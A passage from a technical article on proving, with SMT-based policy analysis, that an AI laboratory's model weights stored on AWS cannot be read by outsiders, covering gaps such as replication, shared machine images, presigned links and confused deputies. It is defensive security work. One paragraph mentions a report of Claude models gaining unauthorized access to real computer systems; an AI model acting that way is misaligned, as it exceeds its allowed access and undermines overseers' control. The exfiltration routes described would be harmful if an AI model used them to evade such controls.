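| Zelkova's formulas and the engine | Not covered by this work |

The isolation proof depends on the last row. Chakarov and colleagues do not compare their engine with Zelkova, and the conformance tests by Barnett and colleagues mainly checked how the engine combines policies. The late mismatches suggest that Zelkova might still mistranslate some wildcards, because people who could read the old engine's source code got some wrong and Zelkova has to translate the same kinds of pattern. Such an error would affect the isolation proof only if the laboratory's policies contained one of the mistranslated patterns.

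The proof also takes as given the policies and the request that the engine receives. AWS services such as S3 call the engine to authorize requests, so S3 must pass it the right policies and describe the request correctly. The proof does not cover that part of S3.

### What counts as public

A solver can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. S3 Block Public Access checks whether a bucket policy is public. AWS wanted customers to be able to turn it on with one click, so the definition of "public" could not depend on further information from them. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, by D'Antoni and colleagues, the check assumes that the accounts, networks and users identified in a policy are trusted, and the policy is public if it gives access to anyone else.

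This definition of public access is unsuitable for isolating model weights, because a policy can name the wrong account. If a statement lets one unrelated customer's account read the weights, the check removes that statement before calling the solver because it applies to one particular account. The solver then correctly finds no public access, even though that account has permission to read the weights.

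A single company may own millions of network addresses, so AWS needed a special rule for them. A policy counts as public if it gives otherwise untrusted callers access from more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses. AWS chose this limit after talking to customers. It is the size of a /8 block, which contains all addresses that share their first eight bits.

SMT solvers don't normally count the solutions to a formula. D'Antoni and colleagues therefore divide the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike and test one address from each group. In their example, a policy lets a user called Alice connect from 14.0.0.0/7 and a user called Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, but denies everyone access from 14.0.0.0/8. Alice and Bob do not count as trusted, because customers choose user names, whereas AWS assigns account numbers.

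| First number of the address | Addresses in the group | Address tested | Allowed? | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2²⁴ | 14.0.0.0 | No | 0 |
| 15 | 2²⁴ | 15.0.0.0 | Yes, for Alice | 2²⁴ |
| 20 or 21 | 2²⁵ | 20.0.0.0 | Yes, for Bob | 2²⁵ |

The total is 2²⁴ + 2²⁵, or 50,331,648, so the policy is public. A single solver query does the whole calculation.

Some solvers cannot handle both strings and arithmetic, so the researchers also devised a version without addition. It works out in advance which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. Here, the last group is enough by itself, and so are the first two together. If X(ip) means that the policy allows some request from the address ip, the policy is public when

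(X(14.0.0.0) ∧ X(15.0.0.0)) ∨ X(20.0.0.0)

The researchers proved that both versions give the right answer. They then tested them on 700,000 policies containing network addresses, with a three-second limit per policy. The version with addition timed out on 13 policies and the other on seven. Both took eight milliseconds on average.

This is impressive engineering, but it doesn't make the question more useful for isolation. The forgotten data-transfer statement allows only 256 addresses, and the policy would still not count as public even if the statement allowed a whole /8 block. If those addresses belonged to a cloud provider, an outsider might be able to rent a machine there and download the weights.

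The laboratory can make a similar mistake when it writes its own question, for instance by leaving `s3:GetObjectVersion` out of reads(a). To catch such mistakes, an engineer can run the check on several deliberately faulty policies and make sure it rejects them all.

AWS had trouble defining correctness for IAM Access Analyzer. Gacek (2020), in *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services*, says that bringing the analyzer to market involved getting users to specify correctness and rethinking what it means. The analyzer's zone of trust at least lets the laboratory choose who counts as an outsider, an option Block Public Access does not offer.

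### Settings that the tool could not read

A formula can cover only the policies the tool has collected. If the tool did not collect a policy that grants access, the analysis can miss that access.

AWS Trusted Advisor, a service that checks customers' accounts and recommends improvements, has a free check that warns customers about S3 buckets that are open to the public. In 2025, the security company Fog Security found that a bucket could be public without causing a warning. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged*, this happened if the bucket policy also denied Trusted Advisor permission to read the settings it needed to detect public access.

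Only someone who could change the bucket's policy could have exploited this, so an outsider would first have needed access to the customer's AWS environment. But a malicious insider or a thief with stolen credentials could have used it to copy data out unnoticed, and an engineer could have caused the same problem by accident.

Fog Security reported the flaw in early May 2025. AWS released an incomplete fix in late May and a full one in late June, according to SecurityWeek's *AWS Trusted Advisor Tricked Into Showing Unprotected S3 Buckets as Secure*. An AWS spokesperson acknowledged that the check had incorrectly listed such buckets as ignored and might have shown the wrong status. Customers should now see a warning when a bucket policy blocks the check. AWS also emailed customers, but Fog Security's founder, Jason Kao, told Help Net Security that the email played down the problem and never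 reached his test account.

AWS later made a similar change to another check. According to the Trusted Advisor change log, in December 2025 AWS added a warning that appears when the service lacks permission to see whether a bucket keeps old versions of its files.

A better solver would not have prevented the flaw. AWS has listed Trusted Advisor among the services that use Zelkova, but no solver can analyse settings it never receives. The mistake was to treat "could not read" as "nothing wrong". A laboratory could easily make the same mistake with a script that requests each bucket's policy and skips any bucket that returns an error. An insider who could edit the policy on the weights bucket would then need to add only two policy statements, one to let an outside account read the files and another to block the script.

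The script should fail if it cannot read something. To test this, an engineer can block its access to a harmless bucket and check that it reports an error. She should also compare the buckets it has examined with a separately kept list, because the script cannot report an error for a bucket it never tried to read. Even complete data can be out of date, since the analyzers take time to detect changes.

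### Timeouts and solver upgrades

A solver can fail by returning no answer or a wrong one. Timeouts are the more visible problem, and an upgrade can cause them even if no policy has changed.

In 2022, AWS reported that it had compared CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, on about 15,000 Zelkova queries, with a limit of 30 seconds each. cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. After engineers fixed the cause of certain timeouts, CVC4 was still twice as fast as cvc5 on many of the easier queries.

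AWS also shuffled the same queries, making five versions of each with the parts reordered and the variables renamed. This does not affect the meaning, so a solver should give the same answer. cvc5 solved more of the original queries than CVC4, but its running times varied more after shuffling, and several queries timed out. A change to how AWS translates policies could therefore turn a proof of isolation into "unknown", even if the meaning stays the same.

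Later work suggests that the problem is now manageable for AWS but persists. In 2024, D'Antoni and colleagues still listed CVC4 as one of Zelkova's four solvers, along with cvc5, Z3 and NFA2SAT. NFA2SAT, a newer solver, was the fastest on 15% of the policies in their second test. Outside AWS, *CloudSec* (2023) presents a similar analysis tool for other policy languages and reports sudden drops in the performance of both Z3 and cvc5 on policy queries.

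IAM Access Analyzer reports undecided cases as findings because AWS designed it to minimize missed access. A timeout while analyzing the weights bucket should therefore give an engineer an extra finding to check, rather than hide an outside reader. A laboratory that runs its own solver should also accept only a definite "unsatisfiable" as proof that no outside account can read the weights.

### Checking the solver's answer

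For isolation, the dangerous solver error is a false "unsatisfiable", which means that an outsider can read the weights but the solver reports that none can. This error is hard to notice because the result comes with no example to check. When a solver returns "satisfiable", it can supply an example request, and anyone can check the request by putting its values into the formula. Solvers are large programs, and testers have found many bugs in both Z3 and cvc5, although not every bug produces a wrong answer. Zelkova uses whichever answer arrives first, so each of its solvers has to be reliable. A fast solver with a bug could return "unsatisfiable" before a slower one finds the outside read.

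One remedy is for the solver to output a certificate, a list of steps that leads from the formula to a contradiction. A separate and much simpler program then checks each step. The two-case proof for the weights bucket, which reached a contradiction for each allow statement, is a short example. Real certificates are longer because a solver rewrites the formula before it starts and uses facts about strings and numbers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that the certificate must justify the rewriting and these facts as well as the basic logic.

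Producing proofs often used to require switching off some of a solver's best techniques. Tinelli's *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* describes a redesign of cvc5, partly funded by AWS, that adds only a small delay and produces detailed proofs in the great majority of cases. The cvc5 manual, *Proof Production*, explains that programs can retrieve these proofs directly or convert them into other formats.

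AWS has also worked on certificates for another type of solver that it uses in production. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* that producing certificates slowed the solver by 7.41% on average and 28.8% at worst. Their method is meant for problems with a finite range of values, such as rows of bits and networks, so it doesn't directly solve the problem for policies, which also contain strings.

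Customers of IAM Access Analyzer receive only the verdict. AWS's documentation describes the findings in detail but mentions no certificate, and *CloudSec* notes that Zelkova is not open source. If the analyzer finds no outside access, the laboratory gets no evidence to give to an independent auditor. AWS wrote in 2022 that it wanted to use cvc5's proofs to check "unsatisfiable" answers, but its description of Access Analyzer doesn't mention such checks.

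The policy on the weights bucket is short enough for the laboratory to produce its own certificate by translating the policy into a formula and running cvc5 on it. An auditor could then verify the answer without trusting AWS or the solver, but would still have to check that the formula represents the policy correctly. Quacky, the open-source tool from Eiers and colleagues, can already translate AWS policies, but D'Antoni and colleagues note that the solver it uses supports only strings and whole numbers, so it can handle only some policies.

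## Ways to read weights that a policy analysis does not cover

Even if a policy analysis correctly proves that no principal outside the weights account can fetch a file from the weights bucket, someone outside could still get the weights. The proof protects the weights only if the bucket holds the only copy, programs that read the files do not pass them on, any cloud service that makes a request is acting for the laboratory, and anyone who uses a role's credentials is entitled to do so.

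### Copies outside the bucket

The isolation claim so far covers one bucket, but a laboratory rarely has only one copy of its weights. Training jobs save checkpoints, which are the weights of a partly trained model. Serving machines cache the weights on local disks so that they can restart quickly, and backup systems copy those disks.

Let L be the set of places that hold weights. For each place ℓ, let In(ℓ) be the principals that the laboratory permits to read there. The claim becomes

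∀ℓ ∈ L, ∀q: principal(q) ∉ In(ℓ) ∧ reads(q, ℓ) ⇒ decision(q) = deny

For the weights bucket, In(ℓ) contains the principals of the weights account. That definition cannot work for a checkpoint in the training account, because the job that wrote it runs under a training role. The laboratory must either add that role to In(ℓ), which weakens the claim, or delete the checkpoint after uploading it.

An analysis can check only the places on some inventory L′, so it proves the claim for all copies only if L′ includes every place that holds one (L ⊆ L′). Access Analyzer cannot establish this because it examines who can open a resource, not what the resource contains. The laboratory can require every job that writes weights to record where it puts them, and can regularly search storage for files with a known size or fingerprint. The search will miss weights that have been split into parts or stored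 at lower numerical precision, so limiting who can make copies is also worthwhile.

S3's replication feature automatically copies files to another bucket, so a copy can leave the account without any outsider making a read request. According to AWS's *Setting up permissions for live replication*, S3 copies the files using a role that the customer names in the replication settings. If the destination bucket belongs to another account, its owner must also allow the source account to store the copies there.

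Suppose an insider sets up replication from `lab-weights` to a bucket in the outside account. The role that reads the weights belongs to the weights account, so the read is consistent with the isolation claim. The permission to store the copies is in the destination bucket's policy, which the laboratory's analyzer doesn't examine. The policy on `lab-weights` need not change, so the analyzer may report no new finding. AWS's *Changing the replica owner* describes an option that transfers ownership of the copies to the owner of the destination bucket. The laboratory should therefore restrict who can change replication settings, and check replication destinations against a list of permitted buckets.

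### Which copies Access Analyzer can examine

According to AWS, the external analyzer covers some of the places where copies accumulate, but only those in its zone of trust and Region.

| Copy | What the external analyzer examines | What the laboratory must check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Replica in another bucket | Bucket policy, access control lists and access points | Buckets in accounts outside the zone |
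| Disk snapshot | The list of accounts that can use the snapshot | Machine images that use the snapshot |
| Machine image | Nothing | The list of accounts that can launch the image |
| Container image | The repository's policy | Machines that have already downloaded the image |
| Cache on an EFS shared file system | The file system's policy and how machines connect to it | Copies on those machines' own disks |
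| Checkpoint or cache on a machine's disk | Nothing, unless someone takes a snapshot | Who can log in to the machine or run code on it |

A machine image is a template for starting virtual machines, and its disk contents are stored in snapshots. AWS explains that a customer can share an image without sharing its snapshots, because the system gives each new machine access to them at launch. Suppose an engineer makes an image of a serving machine that has cached weights on its disk, then shares the image with the outside account. The analyzer finds no outside account on the snapshot's access list, but the outside account can still start a machine from the image and read the weights from its disk.

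The engineer can catch this mistake if the snapshots are encrypted, because the laboratory must then also let the outside account use the key. That produces an external finding about the key, though none about the image. AWS doesn't let customers share an image if its snapshots use the default key that AWS manages.

Withdrawing the image later may not help, because anyone who has launched a machine from it can make a new image from that machine, and the laboratory's permissions do not apply to the new image. The laboratory's tags also do not accompany a shared image, so an inventory based on tags would not include it.

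### Programs that read the weights and pass them on

An inference server, the program that runs the model and answers users, must have the weights in memory. AWS decides whether `reader` may fetch the files, but it does not control what the server does with them afterwards. A flaw could cause the server to send the weights to a user, or an engineer could leave on a debugging feature that copies the server's memory to a support system. In either case, `reader` made the only request for the files, and AWS correctly allowed it.

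Access Analyzer would not detect the transfer. A graph tool could represent it only with edges for data as well as for identities. Let D₀ be the programs that can read the weights directly, and extend the set by following the data:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {y : some x in Dₖ can send data to y}

This calculation misses no route if the graph includes every connection, but its result is almost useless for an inference server. The server has to send answers to users, so the final set contains every user. The graph shows that data can flow to them, but not whether that data is an answer or the model's weights.

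The laboratory therefore has to limit what the server can send. It can put a small gateway program between the server and the users and have it accept only text of limited length. It can also cap the rate of outgoing traffic. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

AI agents with access to the weights account need similar limits, since *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The security changes it lists include fewer human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and computing clusters that block all outbound traffic by default. Neither change would show up as an improvement in an external finding, but both reduce the number of programs that could pass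 the weights on.

### Services and contractors that act for someone else

Someone without access can trick a party that has it into using that access for them. The tricked party is called a confused deputy. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes two versions, one involving an outside company and the other involving AWS's own services.

Suppose the laboratory hires a company to monitor its cloud costs and creates a role in the weights account that the company can assume. Another customer of the company gives it the identifier of the laboratory's role and claims that the role is his own. Role identifiers are not secret, so he may have learned or guessed it. The company's software then assumes the role and shows him the laboratory's data. If an engineer gave the role overly broad S3 permissions, that data could include the weights.

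Every policy decision here is correct, because the trust policy admits the company's account and the request comes from that account. An account-level external analyzer reports that the company has access but has no information about the company's other customers.

AWS's remedy is an external ID, a value that the company assigns to each customer and includes whenever it assumes a role for that customer. If the laboratory's ID is 12345, its trust policy requires that value. When the other customer asks for the laboratory's role, the company's software sends that customer's own ID, 67890, and AWS refuses the request. The company must choose the IDs, because otherwise the other customer could choose 12345. The external ID protects the laboratory only if the company's software works correctly, so it is safer to give no contractor a role that can read the weights.

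AWS services can be confused deputies too. A resource policy that admits a service authorizes the service itself, not the person who configured it. One of AWS's sample policies lets the AppStream service fetch a script from a bucket, with a condition that limits this access to one named fleet of machines. If an engineer gave a service similar access to `lab-weights` but left out the condition, an outside customer might be able to configure that service to fetch the weights for them.

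The external analyzer reports no findings for AWS service principals, so it would not flag an AWS service reading the weights. The laboratory's own Zelkova-style check would return that read as a counterexample, because the service's name does not begin with "weights/".

The service can include in its request the resource, account and organization it is acting for, which a policy can test with `aws:SourceArn`, `aws:SourceAccount` and `aws:SourceOrgID`. For the weights bucket, testing the account is usually right, because testing the organization would also accept a service that someone in the corporate account had configured.

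AWS also publishes a resource control policy that applies the organization test to every bucket at once. With e for "the key is present", it denies a request if

service(p) ∧ e(SourceAccount) ∧ (e(SourceOrgID) ⇒ SourceOrgID ≠ lab)

| For whom the service is acting | Result of the resource control policy |
|---|---|
| The weights account | Not denied |
| The corporate account | Not denied |
| A customer in another organization | Denied |
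| A customer whose account belongs to no organization | Denied |
| Unknown, because the service supplies neither key | Not denied |

AWS checks whether `aws:SourceAccount` is present because a request made for an account outside any organization has no organization identifier. If the policy checked for `aws:SourceOrgID` instead, the deny would not apply to that request. The last row is deliberate because some service integrations don't need these keys and would otherwise stop working. For those services, the laboratory has to consult their documentation or refuse access.

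### Presigned links and stolen sessions

A presigned link is a web address that contains a signature made with somebody's AWS credentials. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that anyone who has the link can use it repeatedly until it expires. The link has the permissions of the principal who signed it.

If someone signs a link as `reader` and sends it to a stranger, AWS treats the stranger's request as a request by `reader`. The isolation claim remains true because it does not cover such requests, just as it does not cover those an engineer makes after assuming `reader`. The assumption that a permitted principal is a permitted person fails here. Like most Azure shared access signatures, the link does not appear in any list of access grants. Creating the link changes no policy, so Access Analyzer does not report it.

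How long the link works depends on the credentials behind it.

| Credentials used to sign | Longest life of the link |
|---|---|
| A user's long-term access key | 7 days |
| A role that somebody has assumed | Until the session ends, by default after 1 hour |
| A role attached to a virtual machine | Until the credentials expire, typically within 6 hours |

The weights account should therefore have no users with long-term keys that can read the weights. A bucket policy can further shorten the time a signature stays valid. In AWS's example, a deny statement with the condition `s3:signatureAge` rejects signatures more than ten minutes old. But AWS checks the time only when a request begins, so a download that starts in the ninth minute can continue for hours unless the connection drops.

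A thief who steals the session credentials can do everything `reader` can do, including signing new links. Access logs may show `reader` fetching files from an unfamiliar address, but usually only after the download has started. Revoking the credentials also disables any links signed with them.

Restricting the network is a stronger control, because it applies to links and stolen sessions alike. Let vpc-w be the private network of the weights account. The bucket policy can deny reads unless `aws:SourceVpc` equals vpc-w. With `StringNotEquals`, the deny also matches requests over the public internet, which lack that key. The laboratory can prove that the restriction works by using a stricter upper bound:

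Y = (("weights/" prefixOf p) ∧ e ∧ k = vpc-w) ∨ ¬reads(a)

Here e means that the network key is present, and k is its value. If no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, a stolen link does not work outside vpc-w.

Engineers often need exceptions to a network restriction, and these can give a thief a way to read the weights. For example, AWS's sample restriction doesn't apply when an AWS service makes the request on the principal's behalf. A thief with a stolen session might be able to use such a service to fetch the files, so the laboratory should leave that exception out of the weights bucket's policy if the serving system can work without it.

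### What network reachability tools add

Access policy tools determine whether the cloud would allow a request, but not whether one machine can connect to another, which is what network reachability tools check. Tiros, an AWS tool behind part of the Amazon Inspector security service, does this without sending any traffic.

Tiros combines a copy of the customer's network settings with a formal description of how AWS's network components behave. One version builds a graph whose nodes include machines, subnets (parts of a network), route tables and gateways. The solver chooses the addresses and ports of a hypothetical packet, and these determine which edges it can follow. A machine is reachable from the internet if some choice leaves a complete path to it.

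Microsoft's SecGuru uses an SMT solver to compare sets of network rules, such as firewall rules and routing tables, much as Zelkova compares two access policies. SecGuru shows whether one set of rules admits traffic that another does not, but it does not analyze paths across a whole network.

Neither result implies the other. Anyone on the internet can send a request to S3 without going through the laboratory's network, so the bucket could be public even if Tiros found no path from the internet to the serving machines. A serving machine could also accept logins from anywhere even if the bucket policy blocked every outside account.

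When a policy depends on the network, the policy analysis and the network analysis are useful together. Suppose the policy analysis proves that every successful read comes from vpc-w, and the network analysis proves that nobody outside can connect to a machine in vpc-w. An outsider who has only a stolen link then cannot use it, because he has no machine in vpc-w. He would need a program already inside to make the request for him.

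The two analyses also combine for outgoing data. If a machine m fetches the weights itself, it can send them directly to the internet only if

reads(m) ∧ path(m, internet)

The policy tools can list the roles that satisfy the first condition, and the laboratory can look up which machines use those roles. A network tool can then check each machine for a path out. It may find none for an evaluation machine with no users. The serving machine will always have at least one path, through the gateway program, and the network tool cannot limit what travels along it.

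A machine without an internet path may still have a private connection to S3. A program on it could read the weights and write them to a bucket in an outside account. The network analysis would find no path to the internet and the bucket policy would allow the read, both correctly. To prevent this, the laboratory needs another policy that limits which buckets the machine can write to.

### What a separate encryption key adds

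If S3 encrypts the weights with a key that the laboratory controls, a principal needs permission for both the files and the key. For a read by principal p,

readable(p) = bucket(p) ∧ key(p)

The weights are safe from direct reads by outsiders if, for each outsider, at least one of the two is false. A proof about either policy is enough, and two proofs protect the laboratory against a later mistake in one of them. The upper bound for the key has the same form as before, with decrypts(a) for the actions that use the key to decrypt:

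Y = ("weights/" prefixOf p) ∨ ¬decrypts(a)

The check has to include the key's grants as well as its policy.

Proofs about both the bucket policy and the key policy add little if the same person can edit both. The laboratory could keep the key in a separate security account with its own administrators. An administrator of the weights account could then open the bucket to an outsider but could not give the outsider access to the key. However, the key would be outside the zone of trust of an account-level analyzer in the weights account, which would no longer examine it, so the laboratory needs another analyzer in the security account. That analyzer will report access by `reader` or by the whole weights account, depending on how the engineer wrote the key policy. The laboratory should expect this finding and has to check that no other finding shows access that permits decryption.

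The key also protects encrypted copies, such as a disk snapshot that somebody shares by mistake, as long as the outsider cannot use the key. It doesn't stop someone with a presigned link or stolen session from `reader`, because S3 decrypts the files for `reader`. It also doesn't protect the weights in the inference server's memory. If the laboratory discovers a theft, it can disable the key to make copies that are still encrypted with it unreadable, but any copy that the thief has already decrypted will remain readable.

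## Writing policies so that isolation can be proved

The way a laboratory writes its policies largely determines how hard it is to prove isolation. One bucket policy might block outsiders because none of its many allow statements happens to cover them, while another might have a single statement that denies them all. The two policies may allow exactly the same requests today, but the second is much easier to prove correct and to keep correct.

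### One deny instead of many allows

Suppose that over two years engineers have added twelve allow statements to the policy on `lab-weights`. Some name roles, some admit anyone from a certain network, and some depend on the caller's tags. Let B describe the requests that must never succeed:

B = reads(a) ∧ account(p) ≠ W

If the policy has no deny statements, the laboratory must prove that no request satisfies

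(A₁ ∨ … ∨ A₁₂) ∧ B

This takes twelve arguments, one per statement, and each has to allow for wildcards, missing keys and operators with surprising meanings. Every new statement needs another argument. Now suppose an engineer adds this statement, where 222222222222 is the number of the weights account:

```
{
  "Sid": "DenyOutsideReads",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
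  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-weights/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {"aws:PrincipalAccount": "222222222222"}
  }
}
```

Call this statement D. As with the deny that repaired the bucket policy earlier, the allow statements no longer matter. An allowed outside read would have to satisfy both B and ¬D, so it is enough to prove

B ⇒ D

An engineer can check this by reading D and confirming that it lists every read action, covers every file and has the right account number. Her colleagues can then edit the allow statements without affecting the proof. Because an explicit deny overrides any allow, D should also block access granted through an access control list, and a proof about the twelve allow statements would not cover such a grant.

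D itself could still contain a mistake, such as leaving out `s3:GetObjectVersion`. To guard against this, the engineer can replace `Action` with `NotAction`, which applies a statement to every action except those it lists. If `s3:PutObject` is the only exception, D also covers any read action that AWS adds later, though `trainer` may need a few more exceptions to upload large files. The account number should not contain a wildcard. AWS lists `aws:PrincipalAccount` among the keys for which wildcards have no valid use, since a pattern could match accounts the author never intended.

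### Which requests the deny stops

The condition depends on the account that AWS records for each request.

| Request to read the weights | Value of `aws:PrincipalAccount` | Does D refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| `reader`, from a serving machine | Weights account | No |
| `it-admin`, from the corporate account | Corporate account | Yes |
| An anonymous caller | "anonymous" | Yes |
| An engineer from the corporate account who has assumed `reader` | Weights account | No |
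| An AWS service using `reader`'s credentials | Weights account | No |
| An AWS service acting under its own identity | AWS does not document the value | Yes, unless the value is the weights account's number |

The last row needs a test, although AWS states that a similar restriction based on the caller's organization also shuts out AWS services, such as one that delivers logs to a bucket. This is welcome for the weights bucket, because D refuses only reads and so doesn't block log delivery, which requires writing.

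If the laboratory does need a service to read the weights, it can exempt services by adding the key `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` to the deny with the value "false". The choice of operator is important here because anonymous requests lack this key. With e for "the key is present" and k for its value, the two candidates are

`Bool`: e ∧ k = false

`BoolIfExists`: e ⇒ k = false

For an anonymous request, e is false, so the first condition fails and D does not apply. An exemption meant for AWS services would then also exempt anonymous callers. If D uses the second condition instead, the condition holds and D still blocks them. AWS uses `BoolIfExists` in its sample bucket policies but plain `Bool` in a sample deny for unencrypted connections. By the rules for missing keys, that deny would not stop an anonymous caller.

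D does nothing about the engineer who has assumed `reader`. A narrower deny at least reduces the number of roles worth assuming. It compares `aws:PrincipalArn`, the caller's full identifier, with that of `reader`:

D₂ = reads(a) ∧ p ≠ "weights/reader"

For a role session, this key contains the identifier of the role, not of the person who assumed it. No outsider is `reader`, so B ⇒ D₂ still holds, and the narrower deny is enough to prove direct isolation. It also blocks every role in the weights account except `reader`, including `ops`. The backward search for indirect access then starts from `reader` alone, and the laboratory has one trust policy to examine closely, plus the roles that can edit the bucket policy.

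### The same deny as a resource control policy

`deployer` can edit the bucket policy, so it can delete D. To guard against this, the organization's central administrators can put the same deny in a resource control policy (RCP) and attach it to the weights account. According to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, an RCP applies to callers inside and outside the organization, including root users, even if a resource's owner attaches a policy that gives everyone full access.

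The administrators should attach this RCP only to the weights account. If they attached it to the whole organization, it would stop every other account from reading its own files. A sample policy on the blog One Cloud Please checks the caller's organization instead of the caller's account. That version is safe to apply everywhere, but it doesn't block the training and corporate accounts.

RCPs have several documented exceptions.

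| What an RCP does not restrict | Consequence for the weights |
|---|---|
| Resources in the organization's management account | The weights account must be an ordinary member account |
| Service-linked roles | The bucket policy needs its own deny |
| Keys that AWS manages for the customer | The laboratory must encrypt the weights with a key it controls |
| The permission `kms:RetireGrant` | None for isolation, since retiring a grant only removes access to a key |
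| Services that do not support RCPs | Some copies need other protection |

The services that RCPs support include S3, encryption keys, container image repositories and the service that issues credentials for roles. They don't include disk snapshots, machine images or EFS file systems. AWS's *Perimeter overview* suggests using resource policies for resources that RCPs don't yet cover.

Since RCPs cover the service that issues role credentials, the laboratory can also use one to block indirect access:

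D₃ = (a = "sts:AssumeRole") ∧ account(p) ≠ W ∧ ¬service(p)

This stops `engineer` from assuming `reader` and stops `build` from assuming `deployer`, even if the trust policies allow it. Services must be exempt because an AWS service assumes `reader` on behalf of the serving machines. Staff who sign in through an outside directory may obtain a role through other actions, so the engineer has to add those actions or check the trust policies for them.

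An RCP on the weights account cannot restrict a bucket in someone else's account, so it does not stop an insider from copying the weights out. A service control policy can stop this because it limits what the account's own roles may do. The administrators could deny `s3:PutObject` and `s3:ReplicateObject` (the action that S3 replication uses) unless the destination belongs to the weights account. The policy would check this by comparing `aws:ResourceAccount`, the destination owner's account number, with the weights account's number. Any legitimate exports would need exceptions.

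These policies move the power to open the bucket from the weights account to the organization's central administrators, who can edit or detach the policies. An RCP also stops applying if the account leaves the organization. A graph of indirect access should therefore include everyone who can act as a central administrator or remove an account from the organization. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes an arrangement in which AWS manages the organization-level policies, which it is releasing to a limited number of customers. A customer with that arrangement has to trust AWS not to change those policies.

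AWS's *Resource control policy examples* warns that a deny statement in a resource control policy (RCP) can accidentally block AWS services. AWS advises trying an RCP on test accounts first, checking the logs for denied requests, and reviewing external access findings to see what the organization already shares.

### Checks before a change takes effect

A laboratory can also check a policy before attaching it. IAM Access Analyzer has offered custom policy checks since November 2023, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). Engineers usually run these checks in the pipeline that reviews and deploys software, so that a failed check can halt the deployment. AWS added the check for public access in June 2024 (AWS, 2024).

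| Check | What the engineer supplies | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| No new access | An existing policy X and a new policy X′ | No request satisfies X′ ∧ ¬X |
| Access not granted | A policy X and a list of actions, resources or both | X allows none of the listed actions on any of the listed resources |
| No public access | A resource policy and the type of resource | The policy gives no public access to that type of resource |

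All three use Zelkova. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* states that a check fails in the rare cases where the analysis is inconclusive, so a pass is strong evidence about the submitted policy.

Two of the checks are unsuited to the weights bucket. AWS documents action and resource inputs for *CheckAccessNotGranted* but no principal input, so the check fails for any bucket policy that gives `reader` the access it needs. The public access check would pass a policy that gave the whole corporate account access to the weights.

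An engineer can give the check for new access an upper bound in place of the existing policy, so that it tests whether the new policy allows anything beyond that bound. AWS publishes sample bounds. For the weights bucket, the bound Y would let `reader` do anything and let everyone else do anything except read. Y has to name `reader` rather than the weights account because the checks use only the text of the two policies and, according to AWS, cannot compare values of `aws:PrincipalAccount` or `aws:PrincipalOrgID`. For the same reason, the narrower deny D₂ suits these checks better than D. AWS recommends access previews for checking outside accounts' access because a preview uses the analyzer's zone of trust.

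Suppose an engineer proposes changing `trainer`'s permission from `s3:PutObject` to `s3:*Object`. According to AWS's documented rules, the checks should give the following results. The third column uses `s3:GetObject` as the listed action.

| Proposed bucket policy | No new access, compared with the current policy | Access not granted | No public access | No new access, compared with Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
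| No change | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `s3:*Object` for `trainer`, and no deny | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `s3:*Object` for `trainer`, with D₂ already in the current policy | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A new statement that lets anyone read, and no deny | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the second row, the comparison with Y fails because `trainer` could read the weights. With D₂, `trainer` cannot read them, and that comparison passes. The comparison with the current policy still fails, because `s3:*Object` also includes `s3:DeleteObject` and `trainer` could now delete the weights. Deletion doesn't threaten isolation, but somebody should review the change.

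If each version is compared only with the previous one, approving a failed check makes the faulty policy the new baseline, and every later comparison accepts the same fault. Comparing each version with a fixed bound avoids this. When a check fails, AWS returns the index of only one responsible statement, and its identifier if it has one, so the engineer may have to correct several statements one at a time.

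The "access not granted" check is more useful for identity policies. The laboratory can require that no new role receives `s3:PutBucketPolicy` on `lab-weights`, since anyone with that permission could remove the deny statement. The check also detects permissions granted through wildcards. In AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, a policy that allowed `dynamodb:Delete*` failed a check for `dynamodb:DeleteTable`.

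A check helps only if every change has to pass it. An attacker who controls `build` in the corporate account could skip the check and change the bucket policy through `deployer`. The laboratory should therefore run the weights account's deployments from inside that account, and let only the role that runs them edit the policies there.

### How Stedi simplified a similar proof

Stedi, which sells software for storing and processing data, wanted to prove that no Stedi employee or account can ever access a customer's data. This is close to the isolation claim, except that the outsider is Stedi itself, which runs the service. Each customer has a separate AWS account. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a tool meant to show that Stedi has no access to the data.

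The tool uses the solver Z3. It gathers the allow and deny statements from all the policies attached to a role and treats them as one large policy R. It then compares R with a set of permissions P, such as reading and writing files, by asking two questions:

allowed: no request satisfies P ∧ ¬R

prohibited: no request satisfies P ∧ R

If only the first formula has no solution, the role can do everything in P. If only the second has no solution, the role can do nothing in P. The tool reports any other result as inconclusive.

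Stedi's engineers simplified the proof in several ways. They used roles only, not individual users, and they expected no more than four wildcards. An employee might switch through several roles before reaching one in a customer's account, and finding such chains would normally require a graph search. To avoid the search, Stedi copied its organization-level policies into each customer's account and examined every role there.

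In one test, Jeon and colleagues looked for roles other than the customer's own that could both fetch and store files. The tool found the three they expected and returned an inconclusive result for a fourth, which could fetch any file but not store any. For confidentiality, that role is as dangerous as the other three. A laboratory should test for read access separately and accept only a result of "prohibited" as evidence of isolation.

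In a speed test on 1,000 randomly generated policies, the median time was 58 milliseconds, and 90% took less than 265 milliseconds. The slowest took 12.6 seconds, and the engineers had seen other cases take a minute or more. Wildcards were the main cause of these slow times.

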